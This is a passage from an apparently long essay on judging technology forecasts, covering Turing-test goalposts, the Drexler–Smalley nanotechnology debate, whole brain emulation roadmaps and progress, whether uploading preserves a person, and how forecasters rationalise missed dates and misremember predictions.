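Enthusiasts often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by asking for something else once a machine does what they had said would show intelligence. Sometimes the accusation is fair, but sometimes the sceptics are right to change the test. A test stands in for something harder to observe, and if a machine can pass without having that thing, the test was a poor one. Similarly, a doctor who finds that a blood test comes out positive in healthy patients should stop relying on it.

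Bergen's change of mind about the Turing test looks like a correction of this sort. He accepts that the models passed, but cites a specific finding to explain why passing means less than people expected. The same model does far better when someone tells it to act like a fallible human. He would have had grounds for the same doubt if the models had narrowly failed.

Whether other reactions are fair depends on which claim is at issue. When the results appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, one reader did not want to say that AI had passed until it did so under stricter conditions. That evades Turing's forecast, because Turing himself gave the five minutes and the 70 per cent, but it is a fair comment on the bet, for which Kapor and Kurzweil wrote down stricter conditions in 2002. The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit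 for purpose* (2026) calls for a new benchmark. That is reasonable as long as the old result still counts, a machine could pass the new benchmark, and its proposers would accept a pass.

Sceptics have also revised their own claims. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy. He correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, but he also suggested that digital computers might be near their limit. Dreyfus later denied ever having said that the achievements of AI were impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues think the 1965 text strongly suggests that progress was bounded.

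Enthusiasts can also change the standard for success, usually by lowering it. Kurzweil did so when he counted a few apps as common use. Huang and Brockman announced that AI had reached a goal they had not defined, so critics cannot show that they are wrong. The AI critic Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed, with success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. People may disagree with the choice of tasks, but if GPT-6 Astra fails at three of them, Marcus can say it fell short without changing his standard.

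A change that always helps the person making it is a warning sign. Kurzweil's rejection of Goostman went against his interest, so it is more believable than his grading of his predictions for 2009. Brooks's two treatments of "driverless" are more worrying together than either is alone.

Kapor and Kurzweil planned for this problem by allowing changes to the bet's general rules, but only if both men agree and the rules turn out to be inconsistent, unfair, impracticable, or at odds with Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. If either man is unavailable, the committee decides. If Bergen is right that the test measures humanlikeness, Kapor could argue that the rules don't serve Turing's aim and ask for a harder test before 2029, but he would need to persuade Kurzweil.

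## Possible in principle is not a forecast: nanotechnology and uploading

Forecasters of human-level AI can at least argue about how fast existing machines are improving. People who forecast molecular nanotechnology and uploading have had less progress to measure, so they have relied more on showing that the technology is physically possible. Their argument usually has these steps:

1. The laws of physics allow the technology.
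2. People will keep improving the tools needed to build it.
3. At the present rate, the remaining work will take a few decades.
4. Therefore the technology will arrive within a few decades.

Advocates of nanotechnology and uploading tend to argue at length that physics allows these technologies, and the history of engineering decently supports the idea that tools will keep improving. But both points would be just as true if the technologies were three thousand years away. A predicted date depends entirely on a claim about how fast the work will go, and many forecasts leave that claim out.

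The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in a review of US nanotechnology research, gives a timescale and, unusually, states the rate of progress behind it. At the time, chip factories could make wires 90 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and a few laboratories had placed single atoms. The Council saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning materials at that scale, and calculated that industry would get there in about 40 years if the smallest dimension in mass production kept halving every five years. Eight halvings reduce 90 nanometres to 0.35, roughly the distance between atoms in a solid. Physics sets that endpoint, but the date depends on the assumed rate, and if each halving took ten years, the wait would be 80. The Council also warned that the trend might not last, because silicon transistors stop working as they approach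 atomic size and companies might then see no reason to pay for further shrinking.

A sound proof that a technology is possible is still valuable, because it refutes the claim that physics forbids it. The technology might never exist, since people may not bother to build it or may die out first. But if they keep trying, with some fixed chance of success each year, they will almost certainly succeed eventually. The proof does not establish how large that chance is. If it is 3 per cent a year, the median wait is 23 years, and if it is 0.1 per cent, the median wait is 693 years.

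Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that the technology is impossible, and that if it is possible, the hazard rate is 3 per cent a year. They should give it a 30 per cent chance of arriving within thirty years, and a convincing proof that it is possible should raise this to 60 per cent. If the hazard rate is 0.1 per cent, the same proof raises the chance from 1.5 to 3 per cent. The proof doubles the estimate in both cases, but someone who doesn't know the hazard rate still can't tell whether the chance is 3 or 60 per cent.

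### Drexler's factory and Smalley's fingers

*Engines of Creation* argued largely by analogy with living cells. In *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his MIT doctoral thesis, Drexler added calculations and described a desktop-sized factory. Chemists normally let molecules drift in a liquid until the right ones meet. In Drexler's factory, conveyors would carry reactive molecules to mechanical arms, which would press them together at a chosen spot. In one proposed reaction, a tool pushes a small carbon-bearing group into a target molecule, then twists 90 degrees to break one bond and pulls away to break another, leaving the carbon behind. Drexler calculated that suitable reactions could run about a million times a second with very few errors. The factory would join small parts into larger ones and eventually into whole products, including more factories.

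Drexler described this work as "demonstrating the possibility of a class of as-yet unrealizable devices", a careful claim with no date. The dates that circulated with it had much weaker support. The Foresight Institute's 1994 planning advice allowed twenty years for those counting on the benefits, a period that ended in 2014. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that molecular assembly would help to overcome disease and poverty "by the 2020s". This prediction has failed if the phrase means by 2020, and has three years left if it means by the end of the decade.

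The Foresight Institute (2004) reported an estimate by the chemist Nadrian Seeman, who had shown students a list of the field's ten major challenges. A year later researchers had met three of them, and Seeman concluded that at this pace molecular manufacturing would come into commercial use "sooner rather than later". At three challenges a year, researchers would have met all ten in 2006. But researchers usually solve the easier problems first, so the number solved is a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

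The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering hollow cages of carbon atoms, thought no date could be given for the assembler because it could not work. He argued in a 2001 *Scientific American* article that a reaction involves many atoms at once, and that an assembler would need a finger to control each of them. The fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. He wrote that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers", a phrase the Foresight Institute quoted when defending Drexler.

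*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters in which the two men debated whether such machines could work. Drexler replied that none of his designs had the fingers Smalley had objected to, and that enzymes and ribosomes position molecules without them. Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but pointed out that they need water and that living things cannot make silicon crystals, steel or copper. He asked what chemistry the assembler would use instead. Drexler answered that the factory would contain no enzymes. He said machines would prevent most unwanted reactions by controlling the position of each molecule, and designers would choose only reactions that work under those conditions. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that the list of reliable ones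 would be "very, very short".

The main question is how long that list is, and experiments could answer it one reaction at a time. In 2003 neither man had many experiments to cite. Smalley still concluded that the machine could not exist, and he took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a sign that Drexler secretly agreed. That inference is poor, because people usually lack a working strategy for things that nobody has built yet. Drexler called direct control of molecules "both achievable and revolutionary" based on calculations and parallels in biology.

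Drexler's opening letter quoted Smalley's own maxim that scientists who call something possible are probably underestimating how long it will take, while those who call it impossible are probably wrong. Both parts may well apply to this dispute, but the four letters give readers no basis for choosing between 2030 and 2130 as the date the technology might arrive.

### What the 2006 assessment found

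Congress had asked whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible for manufacturing materials and devices. In self-assembly, molecules form a stable pattern by themselves, as water molecules do when water freezes. The National Research Council answered yes, since manufacturers already made membranes and simple medical sensors this way.

Self-assembly alone is unlikely to produce anything very complex, though, because it cannot correct mistakes. If each joining step goes wrong one time in a million, an object with 10,000 parts is perfect 99 per cent of the time. With a million parts the figure is 37 per cent, and with ten million it is about 1 in 22,000. Cells and factories avoid this problem by checking and sorting parts as they go. The Council therefore asked more broadly whether people could build complex systems from molecules by more elaborate means, which led it to Drexler's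 proposal.

The Council answered that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of Drexler's proposed systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". His arguments used accepted science, but researchers had not demonstrated many of the key ideas in a laboratory. The Council also explained that the calculations did not amount to a research plan, because a computer model can show that a structure would be stable once it existed, but not how to make it. Many of Drexler's parts required tools that did not exist either.

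The Council compared *Nanosystems* with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, and with current studies of space elevators. Tsiolkovsky was right, and the first satellite reached orbit 54 years later. Nobody has built a space elevator. Even when visionary engineering of this kind is sound, its readers may have no idea whether they will live to see the result. The Council recommended that researchers define some basic experimental steps towards the long-term goal, which would have given people a way to check progress.

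### Why people say both that nanotechnology arrived and that it failed

Drexler used the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s for work based on assemblers. Other scientists soon applied it to research on very small structures. According to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), the US government's programme defines the field partly by scale, roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. Fine powders and coatings meet the size criterion, as did the wires on an ordinary computer chip in 2006. By 2003 Drexler had stopped using the word and was calling the original goal "molecular manufacturing".

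The change of meaning mattered because the old vision helped win funding for the new research. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that US politicians were voting to fund nanotechnology with Drexler's factories in mind, while the industry's mainstream had modest aims such as stain-resistant trousers. Nanotechnology has arrived in chips and trousers, but the factories have not come, so a judge can choose to count a forecast that mentions only "nanotechnology" as a success or a failure.

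Researchers have made progress towards atomic control since then. In 2012 physicists in Australia made a transistor whose working part is a single phosphorus atom, placed in silicon with a scanning tunnelling microscope. In 2013 chemists led by David Leigh in Manchester built a molecular machine that moves along a strand and joins amino acids in order, as a ribosome does, though far more slowly. Biochemists now use AI to design proteins that do not occur in nature. These results make it harder to believe that atomic control is impossible in general. As of December 2026, however, nobody has built a machine that can follow arbitrary instructions to assemble large objects, or one that can copy itself.

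### A roadmap for uploading

Moravec's *Mind Children* describes uploading as surgery on a conscious patient. A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of the brain and writes a program that behaves the same way. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the program, and once the two feel the same, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty and the patient is running on a computer. This vivid description gives readers little they could check before the operation.

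In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) acknowledged that discussion of a technology that exists only in theory is vulnerable to "handwaving" and untestable claims. To address this, they adopted the computer scientist Nick Szabo's idea of "falsifiable design", in which designers identify their untested assumptions and propose experiments to reduce the uncertainty.

Their key assumption is that a brain can be emulated without copying its workings below some level of detail. Software that imitates an old computer, for example, copies what happens to the computer's bits but ignores the electrons in its circuits. If brains have a similar cut-off, perhaps at the level of synapses (the junctions between neurons), an emulation can leave out individual molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that uploading would be infeasible if researchers proved that no such cut-off exists, so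 even the claim that uploading is possible can be refuted.

An informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford suggested three plausible levels of detail. For each one, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough computing power, using both the slower price trend of ordinary computers and the faster trend of supercomputers.

| What the emulation includes | Operations per second | Slower trend | Faster trend |
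|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire, and their connections | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Also the electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| Also the concentrations of important chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |

The years range from 2019 to 2087, even though every row assumes that uploading is possible and that computers keep improving on trend. They vary because we don't know how much detail a brain emulation needs or how fast prices will fall. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if the middle level of detail is enough, and that emulation of simple mammals should be possible one or two decades earlier. This prediction is much easier to criticise than "some day" because it states a condition and a deadline.

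The faster trend is wrong about the price of its starting point, a supercomputer that reached 10¹⁵ operations per second in 2008. That machine cost about $100 million, not $1 million. The column makes more sense as a forecast for the world's most powerful computers, and as that it has been quite accurate. In 2022, three years after the date in the table, Frontier in Tennessee became the first machine to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard test.

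Yet nobody used Frontier to emulate a human brain, because computing power turned out not to be the main obstacle. Sandberg and Bostrom had expected the most likely obstacles to be computing power and money for scanning facilities. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the main barrier is now a shortage of good experimental data. A trend can give a date only for what it measures, and this one measured computing power, not the supply of data.

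### Markram's ten years

In 2009, a year after the roadmap, the neuroscientist Henry Markram gave a much earlier date. He led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which made detailed computer models of brain tissue. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* quotes him as saying that it was "not impossible to build a human brain" and that "we can do it in 10 years". The first claim does not support the second. In 2006, according to Boston University's *Mind over matter*, he had said that the work might not be finished "in our lifetime". In both years, the only animal with a complete wiring map was a worm with 302 neurons.

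Markram repeated the ten-year figure at a TED conference in July 2009 and added that, if the project succeeded, it would send a hologram to talk to the audience. Orbiter (2019) reported on the tenth anniversary that he had not succeeded.

By then Markram had a much larger budget. In 2013 the European Commission launched the Human Brain Project, and Markram, its founder, said that it would simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that many neuroscientists were sceptical, and that the project eventually received €607 million of a promised €1 billion. It ended in 2023. Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* reports that it did not build a whole human brain in a computer.

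The project also produced much other science. Helmholtz's *Human Brain Project celebrates successful completion* (2023) lists a three-dimensional atlas of the brain, models of individual patients' brains for treating epilepsy and Parkinson's disease, a shared research infrastructure called EBRAINS, and more than 3,000 publications. According to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, an independent panel judged the ten years very positively. These results have no bearing on whether the forecast came true, though a funder might reasonably be pleased with them. The Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* gives a fair idea of how far the modelling had got by 2024. The project's final aim was a reference model of a whole mouse brain, built partly by inferring what nobody had measured.

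### How far brain emulation has got

With the roadmap's intermediate steps, people can describe progress without arguing about the final date. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field 17 years after the roadmap.

| Step in the 2008 roadmap | Progress |
|---|---|
| Scan tissue finely enough to see synapses | Done for whole fly brains and for about 1 mm³ of mouse and human cortex |
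| Map all the wiring of a small animal | Done for the worm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly; under way for the larval zebrafish |
| Record how all the neurons behave | Not done for any animal; the best results cover about 50% of neurons in the worm and 80% of the brain in the larval zebrafish |
| Emulate a worm or an insect | Models reproduce some behaviours, but none scores highly on all ten of the review's measures |
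| Emulate a mouse | About 0.2% of the brain mapped |
| Emulate a human | Less than a millionth of the brain mapped |

Mapping neurons has progressed much faster than recording their activity. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain presented a map of the male fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. But a wiring map shows which neurons connect and leaves out much of how they behave. Researchers can take as long as they like to slice and photograph a dead brain, but they have to record activity while the brain is alive and working. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this difference to persist in mammals. They hope to learn from small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour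 from its structure, and describe this as an unsolved problem.

The worm's case shows that one step toward emulation may not lead quickly to the next. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, and in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an emulation of a small invertebrate, but no one has yet emulated the worm faithfully. Lack of effort may be part of the reason, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

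Any predicted date for a human wiring map depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. Going from one cubic millimetre to a whole human brain takes about 20 doublings, which would take about 20 years if the largest mapped volume doubled every year and about 60 if it doubled every three years. AI may well speed this up. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that a map of the mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Newer AI methods make so few tracing errors that, at least for cubic-millimetre volumes, correction now costs about as much as imaging. A forecaster who expects AI to transform the rest of neuroscience in the same way can defend an early date, but that date then also depends on a forecast about AI.

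In March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) explains that the team took the wiring map of a fly's brain, added a simple model of how neurons fire, and connected it to a simulated body, which then walked, groomed and fed. He reported 91 per cent "behavior accuracy", but admitted that the simulated fly could not form long-term memories and that the team had to guess at the brain's link to the muscles because nobody had scanned the body.

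The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the walking and grooming came from the simulated body. Its programmers had built in those routines, and the brain model only switched them on. The Foundation, which promotes brain emulation and so has no obvious reason to play down a success, argues that even a random signal could make such a body look like a fly. Researchers could check this by scrambling the brain model's wiring and running the demonstration again. If the fly still walked to its food, we would learn little about the brain model from its walking. The Foundation wants researchers to compare activity inside the model with activity inside a living fly, and to check whether the copy has the memories of one particular animal. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a similar test in 2008, in which researchers train an animal, scan it, and see whether the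 emulation remembers the training.

Eon also wants to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years, according to *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*. People can check that prediction in about March 2028, but Eon looks very unlikely to meet it. Schons cites an estimate that collecting the images alone would take 20 electron microscopes five years. Collecting them in two years would take 50 microscopes or a much faster method, and the emulation would still have to be built afterwards. A longer project began in November 2026, when Stanford University announced plans for a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that scientists will spend five years collecting data to train the model, and that its usefulness and feasibility are in doubt.

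A model can match a brain's outputs without working as a brain does. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. Any forecast of a "digital brain" should therefore specify whether the brain would be emulated or only imitated, because a convincing imitation is much easier to build.

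### Would the person survive?

Making an accurate copy of a brain is different from ensuring that the person survives. Andregg conflates the two in writing that a successful upload "should feel like you", but Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish them. One of their success criteria is that the emulation's activity resembles the original brain's more than any other brain's. Another is that people who knew the original cannot tell from the emulation's answers that they are talking to a copy. Researchers could test both. A further criterion requires the emulation to be a continuation of the original person, but Sandberg and Bostrom set it aside as philosophical.

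No measurement of the copy's behaviour can settle whether the original person survived. A faithful copy would remember the person's whole life up to the scan, so it would sincerely say that it had survived. It would say the same if the original person had died and somebody new had begun with the same memories. The copy's testimony is equally likely in both cases, a likelihood ratio of 1, and a more accurate copy would not change that. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that even a physical duplicate of the brain might fail this criterion while meeting all the others.

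The difficulty is clearer if two copies are run. Each would sincerely claim to be the original and have the same memories. Two different people cannot both be the one person who was scanned, so at least one of them would be wrong, and nothing in its behaviour would show it. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued from cases like this that strict identity is not what matters. He thought that having a future person with one's memories and character, linked to one's present mind in the right way, is about as good as ordinary survival. On that view, both copies give the original what he or she had reason to want. The disagreement is about what survival consists of, so people could know every fact about the brain and the copies and still not agree.

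Moravec's layer-by-layer surgery does not avoid the problem, even though the patient stays awake throughout and never notices a break. Each program does exactly what the tissue did, including producing the words "I feel the same", so the patient would report no change whether or not anything had been lost. The report is therefore not a good reason to find gradual replacement more reassuring than a sudden copy, as many people do, though they may have good philosophical reasons.

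The question has practical consequences because current methods of mapping a brain at the level of synapses destroy it. Someone who chose to be uploaded this way would have to decide before the scan whether the copy would continue their life. Afterwards only the copy could be asked, and it would say yes whether or not that was true.

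## What happens after the date passes: excuses, reinterpretation and forgetting

Markram's ten-year deadline passed in 2019 without an emulated human brain, and Simon's twenty-year deadline passed in 1980 without machines that could do every kind of work a person can. After a miss like this, a forecaster can admit the mistake or explain why it should not count. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected such explanations for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a study that ran for almost twenty years. He asked experts on politics and economics for the probabilities of events such as a change of government, and compared their answers with what happened.

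Many of the experts whose forecasts failed did not accept that they had been wrong. LeCompte's review of the book *Expert Political Judgment*, published under the same title, lists seven defences they used. Each can be fair in the right circumstances.

| Defence | When it is fair |
|---|---|
| The test was flawed | The wording was ambiguous, or the forecast had a condition that never came about |
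| An outside shock intervened | The forecaster had excluded such shocks in advance, and this one did block the event |
| It nearly happened | Independent evidence shows how close it came, and rivals get the same allowance |
| Only the timing was off | The forecaster gives a new date and a reason for the delay that people can check |
| The future is unpredictable | The forecaster said so beforehand and takes no credit for successes |
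| It was the right mistake to make | The forecaster said beforehand that the opposite error would cost more |
| It was bad luck | The forecaster gave a probability, and misses are about as common as it implied |

Whether forecasters can fairly blame an outside shock for a missed date depends mostly on what they said at the start. Legg assumed no nuclear war or similar upheaval when he gave his dates for AGI, so he could fairly have blamed one if it had happened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included war and pandemics in their estimate and gave each a probability, so they could not use that excuse. Most forecasters don't mention shocks. Their excuse is weaker than Legg's, because thirty years will usually bring a recession, a funding cut or a pandemic, and a long-range forecast ought to allow for them.

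People who warn of catastrophe are the most likely to say that they made the right mistake by erring on the safe side. The Foresight Institute used this reasoning properly in 1994, when it told people worried about a competitor's assemblers to plan on ten years and made clear that this was a cautious assumption. A 5 per cent chance of disaster can justify expensive precautions. But someone who believes the chance is 5 per cent and announces 50, because 5 wouldn't frighten anyone, has misreported their belief and can't later call that prudence. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock tried adjusting his scoring to favour experts who had erred on the safe side, but this did not close the gap between the worst forecasters and the rest.

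Near misses are harder to judge, because nobody can observe what almost happened. Experts often asked Tetlock to excuse a failed forecast because it had nearly come true, but Collins notes that almost none of them excused other people's failed forecasts for the same reason. One remedy is to rescore everybody as if the event had occurred. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) does this with forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Pretending that Iran had obtained the bomb before 2022 increased the specialists' lead over the generalists, while pretending that a nuclear war had taken place eliminated it. Letting forecasters choose which near misses count would therefore let them influence the result.

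### How far people change their minds

The defences matter because they affect what people believe next. Tetlock called experts who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs" and those who draw on many smaller ideas "foxes", after an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. He asked the experts how likely various outcomes were if their own view of the world was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. He could then use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much each outcome should change their confidence in their own view.

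LeCompte reports that when their forecasts failed, hedgehogs changed their views by 19 per cent of the required amount and foxes by 59 per cent. When their forecasts succeeded, hedgehogs changed theirs by 80 per cent of the required amount and foxes by 60 per cent. Foxes fell short by about the same amount in both cases, whereas hedgehogs fell short mainly when their forecasts had failed.

An invented example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose an expert is 80 per cent sure of a theory that gives an event an 80 per cent chance, while a rival theory gives it 40 per cent. If the event does not happen, the expert's confidence should fall to 57 per cent, but a typical hedgehog's falls only to 76. Then a second event with the same odds does happen. The hedgehog makes most of the increase this justifies and ends at 84 per cent. Together, the two results count against the theory and should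 have lowered the expert's confidence to 73 per cent, but the hedgehog is now more confident than at the start. A typical fox ends at 75 per cent.

### Does the repaired theory predict anything?

Scientists also defend theories that have made a wrong prediction, and sometimes they are right to. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where that planet should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit without it.

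Imre Lakatos built a test around this sort of difference. He thought scientists should judge a whole research programme, meaning a set of core ideas and the adjustable assumptions around them, by how it changes over time. A programme is *progressive* if the changes made to absorb failures also predict new things and some of those predictions come true, and *degenerating* if the changes only absorb one failure after another. By this test, the repair that led to Neptune was excellent. Proposing Vulcan was at least respectable, because astronomers knew where to look for it and could see that nothing was there.

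Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, pointed out a gap in his test. Lakatos allowed that a degenerating programme might recover but set no time limit, so its supporters can always ask for a few more years. Lakatos replied that people may stick with a losing programme if they are honest about the risk, but that somebody must keep a public record of how it is doing. Tetlock and colleagues apply this idea to forecasting by proposing that rival schools agree on bets about the questions that divide them, with "Lakatosian scorecards" to encourage the losers to honour the bets.

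Changing the date is the simplest way to rescue a failed prediction, and it usually adds the least that can be tested. Whatley and Agar (2025) describe how Elon Musk moved the target for missions to Mars from 2022 to 2024, then 2026, then 2028. Good launch opportunities come about every 26 months, so each new date was roughly the next opportunity. Rockets are often late, and the delays may have had good engineering reasons. But a new date alone gives people nothing to check until it arrives. If Musk had also listed the tests the rocket would pass each year, people would have had a reason to trust the new date or to doubt it early.

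### Is Kurzweil right but ten years early?

Some of Kurzweil's defenders say his predictions are right but about ten years too early. He used a similar defence when he graded his predictions for 2009, counting some as "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a few years. Volunteers have since rated most of his predictions for 2019 false, so his defenders now have more failed predictions to explain.

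The ten-year claim can be a reasonable revision if its supporters apply it consistently. The predictions for 2009 should then have come true by 2019, those for 2019 should come true by 2029, and those for 2029 by 2039. Another plausible revision is that everything takes twice as long as Kurzweil expected. Counting from 1999, when he published the predictions, this also gives 2019 for the first list, but 2039 for the second and 2059 for the third. The two revisions can therefore first be tested against each other in 2029, when the second list is due under the ten-year claim.

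A better score in 2029 would not be enough, though. Most of the statements say that some technology exists or is common, and such statements tend to stay true once they become true, so the score will rise with time even if there is no ten-year rule. For 2019, 24 per cent of the volunteers' ratings were "true" or "mostly true". If that is the share of statements already fulfilled, and each of the others has a 5 per cent chance of coming true in any year, the score will reach about 54 per cent by 2029.

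In a fair test, a similar group of volunteers might grade the same 105 statements for the end of 2029, and the ten-year claim would count as refuted if they rated fewer than 70 per cent true. The threshold is a matter of judgement, but it has to be well above 54 per cent, and people should agree on it before the grading. The statements about virtual reality would be the hardest to fulfil. For example, fully convincing artificial touch would have to be widely available, which looks unlikely with three years to go.

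The strictest version of the claim has already failed, because some of the predictions for 2019 came true on time. Kurzweil's best-known prediction, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, may be another exception. If he is always ten years early, a computer should pass in about 2039, and he should lose his bet with Kapor. If he wins, the ten-year rule will have failed again. Defenders could reply that he is on time about software and early about everything else. That would be a new theory, which could be tested as long as they say now which predictions belong in which group. If they wait until 2029 to sort them, they can make the theory fit whatever happened.

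### Remembering a better forecast

Forecasters who remember having expected the outcome do not need an excuse. The tendency to remember it this way once the outcome is known is called hindsight bias. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight* (Bernstein, 2016) traces research on this bias to two studies, one of which used predictions about President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. In that study, *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), Fischhoff and Beyth asked students at two Israeli universities to give a probability to each of fifteen possible outcomes per trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme.

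Some time after the trip, the researchers returned without warning and asked the students to write down their original probabilities again. Anyone who couldn't remember a figure was to give the one they would have given before the trip. The students then said which events they thought had happened. The table shows the percentage of students who misremembered mostly in the direction of hindsight bias, where 50 per cent would mean no bias either way.

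| | After two weeks | After three to six months |
|---|---|---|
| Events the student believed had happened | 67% | 84% |
| Events the student believed had not happened | 64% | 51% |

People evidently find it easier to believe that they foresaw an event than that they foresaw it would not happen. The shift in memory is clearest for outcomes that students had originally thought unlikely. On Fischhoff and Beyth's fitted trend lines, a student who had given an event a 20 per cent chance would typically remember giving it about 61 per cent if it seemed to have happened, and about 20 per cent if it did not.

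The study was small, with roughly 25 to 40 people in each group that answered both times, and only 53 per cent of the students who made predictions were in class for the second visit. Later researchers found the same pattern with other material. Blank and colleagues describe a 1977 experiment on facts, in which people who learned that the story of Aladdin came from Persia remembered having been surer of it than they had been. A 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues found a modest but dependable bias, averaging about 0.4 of a standard deviation.

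It is reasonable to revise one's view of how likely an event was after seeing the outcome. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue. If the first four draws are two of each and the fifth is blue, one should think that blue was always a little more likely than it had seemed. But the outcome doesn't change the estimates people wrote down beforehand, and the students misremembered theirs.

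Experts also misremember forecasts. Many of those Tetlock studied claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had, and according to LeCompte they remembered other people's forecasts as worse than they were. The hedgehogs showed more of this bias than the foxes. Collins reports Tetlock's remark that it is hard to tell people they were wrong when they think they were right. Something similar may explain why Dreyfus denied having said that the achievements of AI were impossible. Moravec also misremembered his own 1988 forecast, though the error did not obviously make him look better.

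The bias also affects people who judge forecasts made by others. The CIA (1999) reissued for its analysts a 1978 article that describes experiments on this. Volunteers who read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, without knowing the result, gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance. Those whose account also said that the British had won put the chance at 57 per cent. Across six such experiments, learning an outcome roughly doubled how likely people thought it had been. Warning people about the bias did not eliminate it.

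The article describes its author's attempt to repeat the memory experiment with intelligence analysts. Suitable forecasts were hard to find because analysts seldom gave numbers and often nobody could tell whether the event had occurred. The results were messy but in the same direction as the original experiment's. (In the Nixon study, the bias nearly vanished with time for events that the students thought had not happened, although the article reports that it grew for both kinds of event.) The article suggests asking, "If the opposite outcome had occurred, would I have been surprised?" This may help a little, but a dated written record helps far more. Anyone who remembers expecting the AI progress of the past three years can check that memory against what they wrote in 2023.

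### *When Prophecy Fails*

Discussions of failed forecasts often cite a flying-saucer group from the 1950s. Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that aliens would rescue the believers first. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, along with several paid observers, joined the group under false pretences. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that its members had made little effort to convert others before the date. When no aliens came, Martin said she had received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood, and the members eagerly began to publicise their beliefs. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. People who had given up a great deal for the prophecy, he argued, could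 reduce that discomfort by persuading others that it was true.

If *When Prophecy Fails* is right, a missed date can strengthen a forecaster's following. But Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, concluded from Festinger's newly opened papers that the book's central claims are false and that the three psychologists who wrote it knew this. The group had been seeking converts for months before the date. In the spring of 1954, Martin was already writing down messages, which she said came from aliens, telling her to spread the news. That September a magazine printed a letter about the prophecy, although the book says that apparently nobody published it. Kelly reports that the group dissolved soon after the date and Martin recanted.

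The researchers also changed what they were observing. Martin treated Riecken as a figure of spiritual importance, "Brother Henry". On the night the prediction failed, Riecken mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out. He told the physician Charles Laughead, one of the leading believers, that he was struggling with his faith, and Laughead replied with a passionate speech. Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin produced the message about the light only after that. Riecken wrote in his own notes that he had "precipitated" the scene indoors.

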